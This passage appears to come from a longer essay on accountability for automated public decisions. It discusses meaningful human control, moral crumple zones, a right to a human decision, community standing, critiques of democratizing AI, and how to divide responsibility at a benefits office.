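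Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. A senior official could satisfy tracing by studying the test results, learning how much time reviewers have, and accepting responsibility for both. Tracking would take more work. The Polish job centres' questionnaire had no answer option for homelessness, and putting a responsible official in charge would not have made the score account for it.

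Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think operators have a duty to check their working conditions in advance. A pilot should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what an emergency requires, and designers should make this possible. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who discovers that ten seconds is too short should say so. A reviewer who could safely have spoken but stayed silent bears some responsibility, though much less than the manager who set the quota.

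Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and a minister who deliberately introduces a cruel benefits system might control it in the same sense. The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. If a finance ministry wants to save money and a claimant wants enough to live on, somebody has to decide how much weight each gets.

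### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, and the operators misread the signs and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers initially blamed human error. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

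Safety rules can also make the operator likely to get the blame. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after the automation handed control to pilots who were poorly prepared to take over. Elish argues that no certificate covered the interaction between the pilots and the automation, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

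Within days of an Uber test car killing a pedestrian in Arizona, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault. Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal and civil liability fell on the safety driver, and they criticise the law for failing to hold Uber accountable.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, which led to many lawsuits against the manufacturer. The machine had indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so its technicians had little way of knowing otherwise. Elish adds that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. They do suggest that unfair blame is more likely when an accident is immediately public and the operator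 seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

A reviewer with ten seconds per case is in a similar position. If a newspaper reports that the office wrongly cut off a family's income, the file will show that the reviewer approved the decision and could have overridden it. Logging every approval is good practice, but it makes this worse if the log shows only who approved what. The office should also record how long the reviewer had and how many cases they handled that day. A reviewer who had half an hour and used ten seconds deserves some blame, but one whose quota allowed only ten seconds deserves very little.

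### A right to a human decision

Some people want a human to make the decision, whoever takes the blame for it. The GDPR gives Europeans a limited right to this. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq asks what could justify such a right.

He mentions a case that seems to support it. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance. She had done nothing to deserve this, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

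Huq first defines the right narrowly, as a right to human judgment after the machine has assessed the person. A right to some human involvement would change nothing, because people already design every machine-learning system and choose its training data. Huq then considers the possible reasons for requiring human judgment at that later stage and concludes that none supports a general right.

He argues that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. One study he cites estimated that using machine predictions at domestic violence arraignments could cut reoffending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He acknowledges that other researchers doubt that anyone can predict whether an individual will be violent.

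Others value taking part in a decision even if it doesn't change the result. Huq replies that American law gives defendants a right to choose a lawyer, and most of them let the lawyer speak for them. He concludes that the law protects their choice of representative more than their taking part in person. He also questions whether a human decision is more dignified than a machine's. A hurried official may judge claimants harshly, discuss their failings in front of them or dislike them, and some people might find an impersonal machine easier to bear.

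Huq would limit machine decisions according to what machines can do. Huq argues that governments shouldn't use them if nothing measurable corresponds to what they want to predict, or if the decision calls for a moral judgment. In other cases, people would have a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a system is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely to be valid are valid. The right Huq proposes is broader and includes due process, privacy and equal treatment.

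He is also wary of individual appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents appealing against their children's low but correct grades, and human examiners wrongly raising them. The same could happen at the benefits office. Suppose 200 of its decisions are wrong, and appeals come from 50 people who received a wrong decision and 250 who received a correct one. If officials fix 40 of the wrong decisions but overturn 50 of the correct ones, the number of errors rises to 210.

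That total treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 corrections restore income to families who need it and the 50 new mistakes are small overpayments, the appeals may still do more good than harm.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) disagree with Huq about what machines can do. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. Relying on what can be counted also changes the decision, because it leaves out everything else. But they agree that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument supports having a person make the decision rather than adding a reviewer at the end. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, and people may come to demand decisions by AI.

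Huq's argument works well against ten-second review, which gives claimants neither a fair hearing nor much protection from mistakes, but less well against an appeal to someone who has time to listen. An audit showing that the background check was accurate on average would not have helped Taylor, because her complaint was about a mistake in one record. Huq's own limits on the argument also leave people quite a lot to decide, since whether a family's hardship justifies an exception is a moral judgment. Rights to a well-tested system and to an appeal are compatible, and claimants would be better protected with both.

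### Standing and better outcomes

A community may also claim a say in whether an authority uses a machine at all. One argument is that participation improves outcomes, because the people a system affects notice problems its designers miss. Another is that these people have standing, meaning they are entitled to a say because the decision affects them, whether or not their input improves it.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions if an AI can produce better outcomes without anyone's participation. Civic AI, the project behind Tang's community-run systems, considers an AI that corrects errors and combines people's preferences more reliably than any democratic process. If better results were the only justification for democracy, there would be no reason to keep it over a benevolent AI autocracy. The project therefore relies on standing, and treats excluding the people affected as a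 failure in itself, however competent the system is.

Huq mentions a case that tests this view. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer. This was a mistake according to the argument from outcomes, but according to the argument from standing, the residents were entitled to make the choice even if it was a bad one.

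But the harm fell on whoever still had a defective pipe, including people who may have wanted to keep the tool and children who had no say. A community's standing to make a decision doesn't settle how much harm it may accept on behalf of its members. It is also hard to say who has standing. A benefits system affects claimants most, but it also affects their landlords, their children and every taxpayer, and giving them all an equal say would leave claimants heavily outnumbered.

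Still, people often have to decide what they want before one outcome can be called better than another. A crew can dig up a pipe to check a prediction, but no test can show how a city should balance the risk of wrongly refusing a family against the cost of overpaying one. An AI could work out the consequences of each option, but it would need somebody's values to rank them. Predicting what the community would choose has the same weaknesses as a jury of predicted votes.

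Once people have agreed on a goal, they may not need to do the work themselves to have standing. As in Huq's point about lawyers, defendants can let someone else speak for them and still be the ones who chose that person. A community could similarly choose a machine that outperforms it, decide what the machine is for, and keep the power to get rid of it. The machine's better results would give the community a good reason to choose it, but wouldn't give an official the right to impose it.

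### The case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He raises five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't respond to a real need for democratic legitimacy.
- It duplicates existing institutions.
- Participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
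- It is morally short-sighted, because the public can overlook problems and create new ones.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

The first objection is convincing for many products. A company that makes a spell-checker doesn't need a public vote on it. The objection is much weaker for a benefits office, which has power over people who can't go elsewhere.

Existing institutions can provide some of the oversight, but only if they know what is going on. Amsterdam's elected council did not learn about the city's welfare model until the month its pilot was due to start. This failure supports Himmelreich's proposal to make the administration more democratic instead of widening public participation. Requiring officials to tell the council earlier would have been cheaper than holding an assembly.

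Participation takes a lot of time. If each of the 447 people in Taiwan's assembly gave eight hours, they spent about 3,600 hours in total, as much as two months of ten-minute reviews at the benefits office. People with spare time and confidence can take part more easily, so an open invitation may give more influence to those who already have it. Choosing people by lottery, paying them and covering childcare would reduce this problem but make the process more expensive.

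The public can overlook a minority's interests, as the voting examples for Anthropic's public constitution showed, and so can experts and officials. Rights that no vote can remove would give some protection against both. Himmelreich's last objection is harder to answer, because a meeting about an algorithm doesn't increase benefits that are too low to live on. Participation can help only if participants are allowed to say that the problem is a lack of money rather than the software.

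Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that sound plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, and mainly object to rejecting it too early. Their defence is fairly modest, so Himmelreich could still be right about particular proposals.

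### Participation as unpaid work or display

Some critics support public control of AI but think much of what companies call participation is free labour or publicity. Community Notes volunteers write and rate corrections for a company that uses their preferences to train its own AI writer. Many presumably enjoy the work or think it matters, so it isn't necessarily exploitation. The complaint is stronger when an organisation repeatedly asks members of a disadvantaged group to describe their bad experiences, keeps what it learns, and changes little.

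Participation is mostly for show if nothing the participants say could stop or substantially change the project, as when Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council. An advisory process can still be useful, but organisers should say beforehand which decisions are still open.

A display of public participation can also shift blame. Green warns that human review can legitimise a flawed system, and a company could similarly defend a harmful rule by saying that the public wrote it. If the company chose the questions and edited the answers, the public would take the blame for something it barely controlled, much like Elish's operators.

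### Responsibility among many hands

Giving more people a say can make it harder to tell who answers for the result. Elish notes that the technology ethicist Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 in 1996 to illustrate "the problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was difficult to identify the people most responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the same point about complex systems in general.

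The same problem can arise within a single decision if a person and a machine go back and forth many times. Chiodo and colleagues consider this an unavoidable drawback of making the process easier to follow.

Responsibility doesn't have to disappear, however. If ten people push a car off a cliff, none of them can excuse themselves by pointing out that nine would have been enough. A panel that votes 60 to 40 is similar. No single vote changed the result, but everyone in the majority helped bring it about and can reasonably be asked for their reasons.

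Courts have also compensated people when nobody could tell who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases in which workers developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, without proof that its asbestos had caused the disease. Parliament soon changed the rule for this cancer so that a worker could claim the full amount from any one employer. Under a similar rule for AI, a claimant could recover the full amount from the benefits office, which would then have to settle with its vendor how much each should pay.

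A group can therefore be answerable if it keeps a record of its reasons, has money to repair the harm, and still exists when someone complains. A company or a city council can meet these conditions. If an assembly meets for one day and then disbands, whoever adopts its recommendations has to answer for them, because the assembly no longer exists to do so.

### An official, a panel or a council

A named official, a randomly chosen panel and an elected body differ in what gives them the right to decide and in what people can do about a bad decision.

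| | Source of authority | After a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Named official | Appointment under the law | Superiors can demand an explanation, discipline or dismiss them |
| Randomly chosen panel | Everyone had an equal chance of selection | The members have usually gone home, and the organiser has to respond |
| Elected body | Voters chose it | Voters can replace it at the next election |

An official is easy to find and can respond quickly, but can also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for mistakes they lacked the power or information to prevent. Elected bodies have the strongest claim to decide for everyone and can provide money. But voters judge them on many subjects at once, and few people will change their vote because of a benefits algorithm.

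A panel has more time to consider one subject, and its members don't face election, but it may not include the people most at risk. If foster carers make up 1% of claimants, a panel of 100 claimants drawn at random has about a 37% chance of including none. The organisers could reserve places for them, but someone would then have to decide which groups deserve places.

Dividing the work would make sense for the benefits office. A panel that includes claimants could recommend how to balance wrongful refusals against overpayments. The elected council could accept or reject the recommendation, approve the system and set aside money for compensation. A named official could then run the system, with the authority to pause it and a duty to report its error rate.

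Splitting the work this way again spreads responsibility across many people, so the office should publish in advance who answers for what. The council would answer for the balance it approved, and the official would answer for running a system with a higher error rate than the council allowed. Caseworkers would answer for the appeals they had time to hear. If the office can spare only ten seconds for a case, the reviewer should not sign the decision. The letter to the claimant should say that a machine decided, name the official responsible for the system, and explain how to reach someone who can change the decision.
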